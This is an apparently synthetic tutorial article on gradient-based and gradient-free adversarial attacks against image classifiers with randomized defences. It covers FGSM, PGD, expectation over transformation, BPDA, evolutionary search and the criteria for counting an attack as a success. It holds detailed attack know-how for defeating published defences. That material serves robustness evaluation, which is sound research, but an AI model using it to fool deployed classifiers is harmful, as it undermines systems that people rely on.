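# Gradient-free adversarial attacks on classifiers with randomized defences

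## Adversarial perturbations, FGSM and randomized classifiers

An image classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that takes an image's pixel values and returns a score for each possible label. It predicts the label with the highest score. An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input, bounded in size, that makes the classifier give a wrong label. The change can be too small for a person to notice. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) gives the example of VGG-19, a well-known image network, which may label a tiger cat correctly but label it "bus" after the pixels are slightly altered. The weakness is older than deep learning. According to the US standards institute NIST (2025), researchers demonstrated it in linear spam filters in 2004, and in 2013 two groups independently found an effective way to produce such perturbations by following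 gradients.

Evaluators measure a classifier's robustness by attacking it, and the standard attacks follow gradients. Some defences randomize the classifier's outputs, which makes the gradient unreliable. Search methods that use only those outputs are an obvious alternative for finding perturbations.

### Size, goal and access

Pixel values here run from 0 to 1, and a colour image has three values per pixel. Two norms are commonly used to measure the size of a perturbation. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, and the L2 norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. For example, the perturbation (0.03, −0.04, 0) has L∞ size 0.04 and L2 size 0.05. Both norms are stand-ins for whether a human would notice the perturbation. Pinot, Meunier and colleagues (2021) point out in *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples*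 that this is hard to formalise. The symbol ε denotes the largest L∞ size the attacker may use.

The L2 and L∞ norms measure quite different things on a large image. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) point out in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that an L2 size of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel by 255 brightness levels, or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each. An L∞ bound lets the attacker change every value at once. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and shifting each by 0.007 gives an L2 size of about 2.7.

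An untargeted attack succeeds when the classifier gives any wrong label. A targeted attack is harder because the classifier must give the specific wrong label that the attacker chose beforehand.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker can see. With white-box access, the attacker knows the model and can compute its gradients. With score-based access, the attacker sends inputs to the model and sees only the output scores or probabilities. With decision-based access, the attacker sees only the predicted label. NIST groups score-based and decision-based attacks together as "black-box" and names the number of queries (inputs sent to the model) as their main difficulty; recent attacks typically need fewer than 1,000. *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (2026) still uses this division to sort attacks. An attacker can also bypass the target model by computing a perturbation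 on a substitute model and hoping that it transfers.

An attacker with access to a classifier's scores can estimate the gradient from differences between outputs and then take gradient steps, or use gradient-free search, which only compares candidates by their scores. Brendel and colleagues treated score-based attacks in general as a form of gradient estimation, and remarked that a defender can severely impede them by adding random elements to the model. Such randomness could also impede gradient-free search, which has to compare the same noisy scores.

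### FGSM

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

x' = x + ε·sign(∇J(x, y))

Here J(x, y) is the loss, which is large when the classifier gives the true label y a low probability. The gradient ∇J has one entry for each pixel value, equal to the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises. The sign function reduces each entry to +1 or −1, so every pixel value moves by exactly ε in the direction that raises the loss. The attack requires one gradient computation.

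A classifier with three inputs shows the arithmetic. Suppose it computes

s = 2x₁ − 3x₂ + x₃ + 0.1

and answers "cat" when s is positive and "dog" when s is negative. The input x = (0.5, 0.4, 0.6) shows a cat, and s = 1.0 − 1.2 + 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.5, so the answer is right. With the usual logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−s)), the gradient at x is about (−0.76, 1.13, −0.38), and its signs are (−1, +1, −1). FGSM with ε = 0.1 gives x' = (0.4, 0.5, 0.5). Now s = 0.8 − 1.5 + 0.5 + 0.1 = −0.1, and the classifier answers "dog".

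No other perturbation with ε = 0.1 lowers s further. A perturbation (δ₁, δ₂, δ₃) changes s by 2δ₁ − 3δ₂ + δ₃, and the L∞ bound restricts each δ separately, so the attacker can choose each one independently. Each δ lowers s the most when it moves the full ε against the sign of its weight, which lowers s by ε times the weight's absolute value. The total is 0.1 × (2 + 3 + 1) = 0.6. A step along the gradient itself, scaled so that its largest entry is 0.1, lowers s by only 0.47, and the answer stays "cat". The same reasoning applies to any loss that is linear in x, with the gradient in place of the weights. The logistic loss is not linear, but it rises whenever s falls, so the best perturbation is the same. Under an L2 bound, the best direction is that of the gradient itself.

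In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, the sign step shifts the output by ε·m·n. This shift grows with n while ε stays fixed, so Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that many imperceptible changes to the input add up to a large change in the output. Their test on logistic regression, where FGSM is exact, supports this. The model's error rate in telling handwritten 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99% after FGSM with ε = 0.25.

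For deep networks the sign step is an approximation, but it often works well. The same ε raised the error of a small neural network on handwritten digits to 89.4%. However, *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that networks are much more non-linear along the FGSM direction than along a random one. This fits poorly with the linear explanation and is a reason not to trust a single step.

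Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps along the sign of the gradient, and after each step moves the result back to the nearest point within the allowed perturbation size. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) argues from experiments with many random starting points that PGD is about as strong as an attack using only gradients can be.

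### Randomized classifiers

A randomized classifier is a function f(x, r) of the input x and random numbers r that the defence generates afresh at test time. A draw is one realisation of r. The same image can receive different scores, and even different labels, across queries, and a gradient computed under one draw may be a poor approximation of the gradient under the next.

This changes what it means for an attack to work. Pinot and colleagues define the loss of a randomized classifier as its probability of misclassification. For a perturbed input x' with true label y, that is the fooling probability

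p(x') = P(f(x', r) gives a label other than y),

where the probability is over draws of r. Against an ordinary classifier p is 0 or 1. Against a randomized one it can be anything between. The randomized ensemble in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) is about the simplest case: the defence holds several networks and picks one at random for each query. If it picks among three networks with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a perturbation fools the first and the last, then p = 0.7. White-box access reveals the networks and the probabilities, but not which network will answer next.

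The theoretical case for randomizing comes from game theory, where a player who mixes strategies is harder to exploit. *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020) models attack and defence as a game and proves that, for any deterministic classifier, some randomized classifier performs better in the worst case. The result concerns risk averaged over draws, so an attack that works only 30% of the time can still succeed if the attacker is able to try repeatedly.

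Randomized defences differ in where they introduce randomness, and the earliest point is the input. *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) resizes a 299-pixel-wide image to a random size from 299 to 330, then places it at a random position in a 331-pixel frame of zeros. This gives 12,528 possible patterns for each image and needs no retraining. Accuracy on clean images drops only slightly. On 5,000 images that the plain networks all classified correctly, the randomized versions were right between 97.3% and 99.3% of the time. Pixel dropping is a similar method. *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (2017) keeps a small random set of pixels and reconstructs the "simplest" image consistent with them, in the hope that the perturbation disappears along with the fine detail.

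Other defences put the randomness inside the network. In *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*, Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018) delete activations (the values that one layer passes to the next) at random, preferring small ones, and scale up the rest to compensate. *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* (2019) compares this pruning with defensive dropout, which deletes activations regardless of their magnitude. Random Self-Ensemble, from *Towards Robust Neural Networks via Random Self-ensemble* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2017), adds noise layers to the network and combines the predictions from several draws. *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise* (2021) describes Parametric Noise Injection, which adds Gaussian noise to activations or weights and learns the amount of noise during training.

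Cohen and colleagues define randomized smoothing for any base classifier. The smoothed classifier returns the label that the base classifier is most likely to give when Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ is added to the input. In principle this label is fixed for a given input, but it depends on probabilities that no one can compute exactly for a neural network. In practice the defence samples noise and takes a majority vote, so repeated runs on the same input can return different labels when the vote is close.

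Diffusion purification cleans an image before passing it to an ordinary classifier. It uses a diffusion model, a generative model that learns to turn noise into images by removing the noise step by step. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) describes DiffPure, which mixes the incoming image with Gaussian noise and then runs the diffusion model to remove it. Both stages use random numbers. There must be enough noise to remove the perturbation, but not so much that it destroys the content that determines the label. Nie and colleagues proved that the distributions of clean and attacked images draw closer together as noise increases. This explains why the noise removes the perturbation, but does not by itself guarantee a correct label for any given image.

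### Certificates and empirical figures

Randomized smoothing differs from the other defences in that it comes with a certificate, a proof that no perturbation up to a stated size changes the answer for a given input. If the base classifier gives the top label with probability at least p_A under noise, and p_A is above one half, the smoothed answer is constant within the L2 radius

R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p_A),

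where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9 the radius is 0.64. Since p_A comes from sampling, the certificate carries a small chance of error. In the usual procedure, which *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds* (2023) sets out, the evaluator runs 100,000 noisy copies of the image, computes a lower confidence bound on p_A, and abstains if the bound is not above one half. The chance of a false certificate is 0.1%.

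On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of test images as correctly classified at an L2 radius of 0.5 and 12% at a radius of 3.0. These certificates guarantee little against L∞ attacks. For an image with 150,528 values, an L2 radius of 0.5 covers all L∞ perturbations only up to ε ≈ 0.0013, about a third of one brightness level.

Empirical robustness is a weaker claim. It is the share of inputs that the classifier still labels correctly after a particular attack, and a better attack can only lower it. Xie and colleagues reported that random resizing and padding raised one network's accuracy from 0% to 96.9% against a strong gradient attack, but the attacker in that test didn't know about the random layers and computed the perturbations on the network without them. They also tested attackers who knew about the layers, but considered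 it computationally impossible to attack all 12,528 resizing and padding patterns at once. The published gains of diffusion purification are also empirical, although Nie and colleagues computed gradients through the whole defence. NIST notes that many proposed defences failed against stronger attacks, and lists only adversarial training (training on perturbed inputs with their correct labels), randomized smoothing and formal verification as classes that have held up.

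### Evolutionary search

An empirical robustness figure is thus only as reliable as the attack used to measure it, and an attacker without a usable gradient cannot rely on random guesses. Goodfellow and colleagues observed that random noise with zero mean has, on average, no effect on a weighted sum of the inputs, because the contributions cancel. The attacker has to use the result of each attempt to guide the next.

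Evolutionary search keeps a set of candidate perturbations and improves it over successive rounds. It ranks each candidate by its fitness, a number computed from the classifier's output. In each round, the search keeps the better candidates and discards the rest (selection), then copies the survivors with small random changes (mutation) and queries the classifier with the new candidates. It stops when a candidate succeeds or the queries run out.

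Take the three-input classifier again, with ε = 0.1, and suppose that the attacker can see s but not the weights. Each candidate moves every input up or down by 0.1. The fitness is s, and lower is better, since a negative s means "dog". The attacker starts with four random candidates:

| Candidate | Perturbation | s | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (+0.1, +0.1, −0.1) | 0.3 | keep |
| B | (−0.1, −0.1, −0.1) | 0.5 | keep |
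| C | (+0.1, −0.1, +0.1) | 1.1 | discard |
| D | (−0.1, −0.1, +0.1) | 0.7 | discard |

None of them succeeds. Mutation now flips one randomly chosen sign in a copy of each survivor. The copy of B becomes (+0.1, −0.1, −0.1), with s = 0.9, which is worse. The copy of A becomes (−0.1, +0.1, −0.1), with s = −0.1, and the classifier outputs "dog". The search has found the FGSM perturbation in six queries without using a gradient.

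The example makes the method look more effective than it is, because there are only eight sign patterns and the attacker could have tried them all. A 224-by-224 colour image has 2^150,528 sign patterns. The example also assumes that the classifier returns the same s every time. If the classifier were randomized, a single draw that added 0.5 to A's score would put A behind both B and D, and selection would discard the best candidate.

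## Checking whether gradients can be used

An evaluator should check whether a defence makes gradients unusable before switching to an evolutionary search, because noisy scores can mislead the search. A gradient computation also returns a number for every pixel value, rather than only the scores of a single image that a query returns.

An attacker may be unable to use gradients because they don't have the model, because the defence contains a step without a useful derivative, or because the gradient changes with each random draw. Only the lack of access rules out computing gradients altogether. An attacker who sees scores can still estimate them, and the basic method is to change one pixel value at a time and record how the loss responds. *Prior Convictions* (Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry, 2018) puts this at 268,204 queries for one gradient of a 299-by-299 colour image.

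With white-box access, the other two obstacles have known workarounds. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) calls a gradient "shattered" when a non-differentiable step destroys it and "stochastic" when it depends on test-time randomness. Some defences have both problems. Pixel dropping, for instance, is random and reconstructs the image with a procedure that has no usable derivative.

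### How noise harms the sign step

FGSM uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so noise does harm by flipping signs. Take a single pixel value, and suppose that its gradient entry varies over draws as a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation s. The attacker wants the sign of μ, which tells which way to move the pixel to raise the expected loss. The average of n independent draws also has mean μ, but its standard deviation is only s/√n. It has the wrong sign with probability

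q = Φ(−|μ|√n / s),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function.

In a linear model, a pixel that moves the right way raises the expected loss by ε|μ|, and a pixel that moves the wrong way lowers it by the same amount. The expected gain is therefore ε|μ|(1 − 2q) per pixel, which is a fraction 1 − 2q of the maximum. If the noise is ten times as large as the signal, so that |μ|/s = 0.1 at every pixel, the formula gives:

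| Draws averaged (n) | Wrong signs | Expected gain, share of maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46% | 8% |
| 10 | 38% | 25% |
| 100 | 16% | 68% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | over 99% |

With one draw, FGSM chooses the right sign for each pixel value only slightly more than half the time. But the gain is summed over all pixels, so even a slight bias towards the right sign adds up. If |μ| is the same for all 150,528 values of a 224-by-224 colour image and the sign errors are independent, the one-draw step raises the expected loss by about 12,000·ε|μ|, with a standard deviation of only about 390·ε|μ|.

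Whether 8% is enough depends on the classifier. In the linear model, a one-draw step with ε = 8/255, a common choice in tests, has the same effect as a noise-free step of about 0.6 brightness levels. That is enough to fool a fragile classifier but not a sturdier one. FGSM weakens steadily as the noise grows, so its "breakdown" under randomness is a matter of degree.

In practice, a random resize shifts the whole picture, so the errors at different pixels are correlated. This doesn't change the expected gain, but it makes the result of any one attempt less predictable. Pixels also differ in how much they matter, which helps the attacker. If s is the same everywhere, the noise mostly flips the signs of small entries, which contribute little to the gain. Suppose |μ|/s is 1 for a tenth of the pixels and 0.1 for the rest. One draw then gets only 57% of the signs right but achieves 40% of the maximum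 gain.

Experiments with deliberately corrupted gradients suggest that attacks on deep networks can also succeed with many wrong signs. Ilyas and colleagues computed the true gradient for 1,000 ImageNet images, kept the correct sign at a random 20% of the coordinates and set the others by coin toss, which left about 60% of all signs correct. One FGSM step with ε = 0.05 still fooled the network on more than 60% of the images. This corresponds to q = 0.4 in the formula above, which takes six or seven draws when |μ|/s = 0.1. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly (2019), in *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks*, extended the test to handwritten digits and to CIFAR-10, which contains 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes. Correct signs for the largest 30% of gradient entries were enough for a misclassification rate of about 70% on all three datasets. These networks had no randomized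 defence, so the results measure tolerance to wrong signs, not how many signs a particular defence will flip.

### Averaging over draws

Expectation over transformation (EOT) is the standard remedy for a gradient that changes with each draw. It rests on the identity

∇E[f(t(x))] = E[∇f(t(x))],

where t is the random transformation that the defence applies to the input. The left side is the gradient of the expected output, which the attacker wants but usually cannot compute directly. The right side is an average of ordinary gradients, and the attacker can approximate it by sampling a few transformations, computing the gradient under each and taking the mean. The two sides are equal because differentiation and averaging can change places when the distribution of t does not depend on x. Stochastic activation pruning breaks this condition, because its deletion probabilities depend on the activations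 and therefore on the image. For that defence the average is only an approximation.

Inside PGD, each step becomes

x ← Π[x + α·sign((1/n) Σⱼ ∇J(f(x, rⱼ), y))],

where r₁ to rₙ are fresh draws, α is the step size and Π moves the result back within the allowed perturbation size. The total cost is the number of steps times n. The number of transformations that the defence could choose from does not appear anywhere. This is why the 12,528 resizing and padding patterns of Xie and colleagues are less of a barrier than they look: the attacker needs a reasonable sample of them at each step, and the error of the average depends on s and n alone.

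The order of averaging and taking the sign matters. Suppose that a pixel's gradient entry is −1 in 60% of draws and +3 in the other 40%. Its mean is +0.6, so the attacker should raise the pixel, but a sign step based on one draw lowers it more often than not. Taking more such steps makes it more likely that the pixel ends up lower overall. If the attacker averages 25 draws before taking the sign, the direction is right about 93% of the time. Order also matters when computing the loss. Däubener and Fischer (2022), in *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks*, note that averaging the outputs and then computing the loss gradient gives the same result as averaging the loss gradients only when the loss is linear. The results differ for the usual cross-entropy loss, so an attacker should match the way the defence combines its draws.

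Däubener and Fischer also show why averaging cannot remove the whole effect of randomness. The attacker computes the perturbation on one set of draws, and the classifier then answers on another. For a linear classifier with two classes, a perturbation of L2 length ℓ reduces the classifier's margin (the lead of the correct label's score over the other) by

ℓ·G·cos θ,

where G is the length of the margin's gradient under the answering draws and θ is the angle between the perturbation and the direction that would lower that margin fastest. The attack succeeds if this reduction exceeds the margin. At angles of 90 degrees or more, no perturbation length is enough. More draws during the attack shrink θ on average, but even a perfect average leaves it above zero, because the gradient under the answering draws still differs from the mean.

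Their experiments on CIFAR-10 and on small images of clothing agree with this. Accuracy fell as the attacker used more draws, but the angle never fell to zero. The number of draws the defence averaged for its own answer made almost no difference. One CIFAR-10 network with random dropout kept 47.2% accuracy under attack when it answered from a single draw and 47.0% when it answered from 100. Even with good averaging, the probability of fooling the defence stays below 1. Gradient-free search does not remove this limit, because the attacker still cannot predict the next draw.

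Averaging over repeated draws reduces variance but not bias. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) proposes a defence that exploits this by adding a shift to the scores in a fixed, misleading direction, so averaging cannot remove it.

### Replacing a non-differentiable step

Computing a neural network's gradient takes two passes. The forward pass computes the output from the input, and the backward pass multiplies the derivatives of all the steps in reverse order, so one step with a derivative of zero makes the whole gradient zero. For example, if a defence rounds each pixel value to the nearest tenth, 0.52 and 0.53 both become 0.5, and the derivative of the rounding step is zero almost everywhere. FGSM then has a gradient of zeros and leaves the image unchanged.

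Athalye and colleagues' workaround is the backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the defence unchanged on the forward pass and replaces the awkward step with a smooth approximation on the backward pass. Many defences clean the image with some function g whose output is close to its input, so the simplest approximation treats g as if it did nothing:

∇f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f evaluated at the point g(x).

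In the three-input example, rounding to tenths leaves x = (0.5, 0.4, 0.6) unchanged, so the approximate gradient equals the classifier's ordinary gradient at x. FGSM again produces (0.4, 0.5, 0.5), which rounding also leaves unchanged, and the classifier labels it "dog".

The attack often needs more steps because the approximate gradient is slightly wrong. Keeping the real defence on the forward pass is still important. When Athalye and colleagues used the approximation on both passes, the attack either failed completely or became many times less effective.

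Thermometer encoding, a defence with no randomness, shows that a missing derivative can make a defence look much stronger than it is. It turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, so that with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its designers attacked it with their own method for discrete inputs, which left about 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031. BPDA reduced accuracy to 1% at half that ε and to 0% at the full ε. Combining the encoding with adversarial training had appeared to give 80% accuracy, but BPDA reduced this to 30%, well below the accuracy of adversarial training alone.

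### The ICLR 2018 defences

Athalye and colleagues applied these techniques to nine uncertified defences from the machine learning conference ICLR 2018. All nine were said to be robust against white-box attackers. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially, within the perturbation sizes that the defences' designers had chosen. The other two used adversarial training and withstood the attacks.

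Stochastic activation pruning was one of the randomized defences in this group. Dhillon and colleagues had evaluated it with single gradient steps, each based on one draw. Athalye and colleagues used a longer attack, averaged the gradient over ten draws at every step, and fixed a division by numbers close to zero that had made the gradients explode. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 9% at ε = 0.015 and to 0% at ε = 0.031. When they counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong in ten out of ten draws, a criterion that favours the defence, accuracy at ε = 0.031 was still below 10%.

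Xie and colleagues' strongest attack on random resizing and padding left 32.8% accuracy. It optimised the perturbation against a small, fixed set of patterns, and Athalye and colleagues found that it overfitted to that set. EOT with fresh patterns at each step reduced accuracy to 0% at ε = 0.031. This targeted attack succeeded on every image, even under the ten-out-of-ten criterion.

Pixel dropping and image quilting, which rebuilds a picture from patches of clean images, are both random and non-differentiable, so the attackers needed both EOT and BPDA. With the strongest of these input transformations, accuracy had stayed above 60% in the original tests, but it fell to zero under the combined attack.

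These results date from 2018 and cover only a few designs, but they undermine the simplest argument for switching to gradient-free search, that randomness at test time makes gradients useless. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), a follow-up on newer defences, concluded that adding randomness rarely helps a defence unless the randomness has a principled role in the design.

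### Whether averaging is needed

Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, tested whether the attackers had needed EOT. They reran five published attacks with the original code, using one draw per step and otherwise adjusting only the number of steps and the step size.

| Defence | Steps × draws with EOT | Success rate | Steps with one draw | Success rate |
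|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random cropping | 1,000 × 30 | 100% | 1,000 | 99.0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 1,000 × 30 | 100% | 200 | 100% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | 500 × 10 | 100% | 500 | 100% |
| Discontinuous activation | 100 × 1,000 | 100% | 40,000 | 98.4% |
| Statistical detection | 100 × 40 | 100% | 4,000 | 96.1% |

For resizing and padding, 200 gradient computations were as effective as 30,000. The discontinuous activation function isn't random, but the earlier attack on it added random noise to the input and averaged the gradients to get a usable one. That averaging was also mostly unnecessary.

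PGD with one draw per step already averages over the randomness, because it adds up many small moves, each based on a new draw. With |μ|/s = 0.1, a single sign step moves a pixel the right way 54% of the time. After 100 such steps, ignoring the limit ε, the pixel has about a 20% chance of being on the wrong side of its starting value. Averaging the same 100 gradients and taking one step would reduce this to 16%. Using one draw per step is therefore slightly less accurate, but it lets the attacker update the gradient along the way. Averaging matters much more for FGSM than for PGD because FGSM takes only one step.

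A controlled test on random rotation supports the same point. The defence rotated each image by up to 90 degrees in either direction, and the attacker had 50 gradient computations with ε = 8/255. Attacks using ten steps with five draws each succeeded on 100% of the images, as did attacks using 50 steps with one draw each. Both had a 99.0% success rate in targeted attacks.

According to the appendix to *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, attacks with one draw per step did better with small steps, and attacks with EOT did better with larger ones. For random cropping, the single-draw attack used a step size one hundredth of the original. An evaluator who turns averaging on or off without retuning the step size may therefore mistake the failure of a badly tuned attack for evidence that the defence is robust.

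Averaging did help once the defence was random enough. Gao and colleagues ran targeted attacks on ImageNet classifiers defended with Gaussian noise. At σ = 0.25, PGD with one draw per step performed well if it ran for enough steps. At σ = 0.5, 100 steps with ten draws each succeeded on 40.3% of images, while 1,000 steps with one draw each succeeded on 34.8%, using the same number of gradient computations.

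Those low success rates are not enough to show that the gradient is bad. In another test, on CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25, a targeted attack succeeded 1.1% of the time against a network that had not been trained on noisy images. That network labelled 14.7% of clean images correctly under the same noise. Fine-tuning it on noisy images raised its accuracy to 77.9% and the attack's success rate to 29.5%. Much of the initial resistance arose because the network handled noise too poorly to produce the attacker's chosen label. Gao and colleagues proved a version of this trade-off for a simple one-dimensional classifier, showing that as it becomes less sensitive to the random transformation, it loses the robustness that the transformation had provided.

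Later results on averaging are mixed. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023) found EOT no stronger than ordinary PGD against its own randomized classifier. *DRIFT* (2025) found a large effect, with robust accuracy against PGD falling at every perturbation size as the attacker went from 5 to 10 to 20 draws per step. Between 5 and 20 draws, it fell by 5.8 points at ε = 1/255 and by about 19 points at ε between 4/255 and 8/255. At the largest perturbation size, it fell by 6.3 points between 10 and 20 draws, so 20 may not have been enough. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), which tested how well perturbations transfer between defences, found five draws much better than one, while ten added little and took far longer.

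The last two studies don't contradict Gao and colleagues. *DRIFT* kept all other settings fixed, so an attack with 20 draws per step used four times as many gradients as one with 5. We therefore can't tell from this comparison how well a longer attack with fewer draws per step would have done. But the comparison does show that an evaluator who fixes the number of steps and averages over too few draws can greatly overstate robustness.

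*A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (2026), by contrast, overstates the case against EOT, citing Gao and colleagues for the claim that EOT has no advantage unless σ is at least 0.5. Their ImageNet experiment covered only σ = 0.25 and σ = 0.5, so it cannot locate a threshold, and its results concern added Gaussian noise. The 2026 paper also reports that EOT was weaker than plain PGD against its own system, which detects unfamiliar inputs. But the PGD attack targeted the underlying score without the smoothing, so the two attacks differed in their target as well as in how they computed the gradient.

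### Choosing the first attack

With white-box access, the evaluator should start with PGD and averaged gradients, using BPDA for any step without a useful derivative. A quick check indicates how much averaging the defence calls for. Compute two separate averages of n draws at the same image and count the pixels at which their signs agree. If each sign is wrong with probability q, the expected agreement is

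½ + ½(1 − 2q)².

For |μ|/s = 0.1 this is 50.3% with one draw and 73% with 100. Agreement close to one half means that a single FGSM step will achieve little at that n. PGD may still work, because it can accumulate a weak signal over many steps.

The evaluator can then try several ways of dividing a fixed number of gradient computations between steps and draws, tune the step size for each, and increase the total until the success rate stops rising. Recent tests often use modest numbers of steps and draws. *TARO* (2026), for example, attacked a diffusion purification defence with 20 steps and 20 draws per step. The evaluator needs to test the final perturbation on multiple draws that were not used in the attack, since *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) found that judging a purification defence on a single draw gives highly variable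 estimates. *Stochastic Security* (2020) argues that attackers should use enough draws to approximate the classifier's expected output before they declare success.

The next step is a gradient-free search, as a cross-check. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) follows this order for a randomized CIFAR-10 classifier with 86.81% accuracy on clean images. A standard set of gradient attacks with EOT reduced accuracy to 76.63%, while Square Attack, a random search that uses only the classifier's scores, reduced it to 81.81%. The gradient attacks should be stronger when gradients are informative, as they were here. If Square Attack had reduced accuracy more, that would have been a warning that the gradients were misleading.

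An evaluator without white-box access has to start from the classifier's outputs, where randomness still helps the defence. Gao and colleagues accept that randomness hinders an attacker with few queries and limited knowledge of the transformations, because the noise makes it hard to find a perturbation that fools the classifier consistently.

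## Stating the search problem: success, encoding, size and budget

Before running a gradient-free search, the evaluator must decide what counts as success, how to score a candidate, which perturbations to allow and how many queries to make. The first decision is simple for a deterministic classifier, because an image either fools it or does not, but when the classifier is randomized, the choice of criterion can make a failed attack look successful.

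### What counts as success

Pinot and colleagues define the attacker's goal as finding the perturbation, within the size limit, that maximises the fooling probability p. In practice, an evaluator must decide whether the attack on each image succeeded, and the usual criteria are one wrong answer, k wrong answers in a row, or a wrong majority.

One wrong answer should count as success for an attacker who can retry with little effort or risk. If each try has probability p of producing a wrong answer, the chance of at least one in N independent tries is 1 − (1 − p)^N, which approaches 1 as N grows for any p above zero. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, call this the "Nag Factor", after the way children keep asking until a parent gives in. They simulated an attacker who resubmits unperturbed CIFAR-10 test images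 to a classifier defended by randomized smoothing. They compared this classifier with a version that used a fixed random seed, and therefore the same noise for every query, so resubmitting an image could not change the answer. The randomized version was less robust than the fixed one at every number of votes they tried, including the original defence's 100 votes per answer.

Requiring k wrong answers in a row is stricter, since a given perturbation passes with probability p^k. *GenAttack* (Alzantot, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) used a genetic algorithm to attack a pixel-dropping defence, with k = 3. The majority criterion requires p above one half, which suits a defence that takes a vote over many draws.

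| Fooling probability p | At least one wrong in 10 tries | Three wrong in a row | Wrong majority in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10% | 0.0001% | no |
| 0.1 | 65% | 0.1% | no |
| 0.3 | 97% | 3% | no |
| 0.7 | over 99.9% | 34% | yes |
| 0.9 | over 99.9% | 73% | yes |

A perturbation with p = 0.3 will almost certainly succeed at least once in ten tries, but it will almost certainly not succeed three times in a row. *An Empirical Investigation of Randomized Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (2019) covers all of these cases with one criterion, which requires the attacker to fool at least a fraction q of n copies of the defence, each with its own random seed. When n is large, the attacker almost always succeeds if p is above q and almost always fails if p is below it. If an evaluator reports an estimate of p for each image, readers can then apply whichever criterion fits their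 situation.

### Success by chance

If one wrong answer counts as success, a search that tries many candidates can succeed by chance. Suppose that a search tries 1,000 useless candidates, and that the classifier mislabels each of them on 1% of draws, the same rate as for the clean image. This rate is realistic, since the randomized networks of Xie and colleagues mislabelled between 0.7% and 2.7% of clean images that the plain networks got right. The chance of at least one wrong answer is then 1 − 0.99^1,000, or 99.996%. A search that stops at the first wrong label will typically stop after about 100 queries, with a candidate that is no more likely to be mislabelled than the clean image.

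If the classifier mislabels useless candidates on 1% of draws and a candidate must be misclassified three times in a row to count as a success, a useless candidate has a one-in-a-million chance of passing by luck. The chance that any of 1,000 passes is about 0.1%. The retests add few queries because only about ten candidates are misclassified the first time and need a second query. If the error rate is 10%, however, the same rule produces a false success 63% of the time, and the evaluator needs six misclassifications in a row to get back to 0.1%. It helps to estimate p for the clean image first, to know how often the classifier errs without any attack.

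The pixel-dropping defence shows how large this error can be. It cut accuracy on clean images from 80% to 40% for the CIFAR-10 network that Alzantot and colleagues attacked, so a single wrong answer would have been weak evidence that the attack had worked. Their attack was targeted, and the classifier had to give one particular wrong label three times, which made accidental success rarer. The attack succeeded on 70% of images at ε = 0.15.

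Gradient attacks have the same problem if the evaluator checks the label after every step. *Keep It Real* (2025) reports a worst-case accuracy of 14.1% for a diffusion purification defence after 100 PGD steps, but warns that the defence's variable output produces wrong labels even for images it otherwise classifies correctly. An image with p = 0.01 at every step would have a 63% chance of getting at least one wrong label in 100 checks.

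A cleaner solution is to separate the search from the final evaluation. Sharad, Truong and colleagues (2018), in *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples*, describe the attack as a game in which the attacker may query the classifier freely while searching, but can submit only one final perturbation per image. The classifier then classifies each submission with fresh random numbers, and the success rate is the share of submissions that fool it. The attacker therefore gains nothing from a lucky draw during the search or from resubmitting the same image with trivial changes. For a deterministic classifier, this is the same as counting the errors on a set of perturbed images. For a randomized classifier, the success rate is itself random, and its expected value is the average p of the submitted images.

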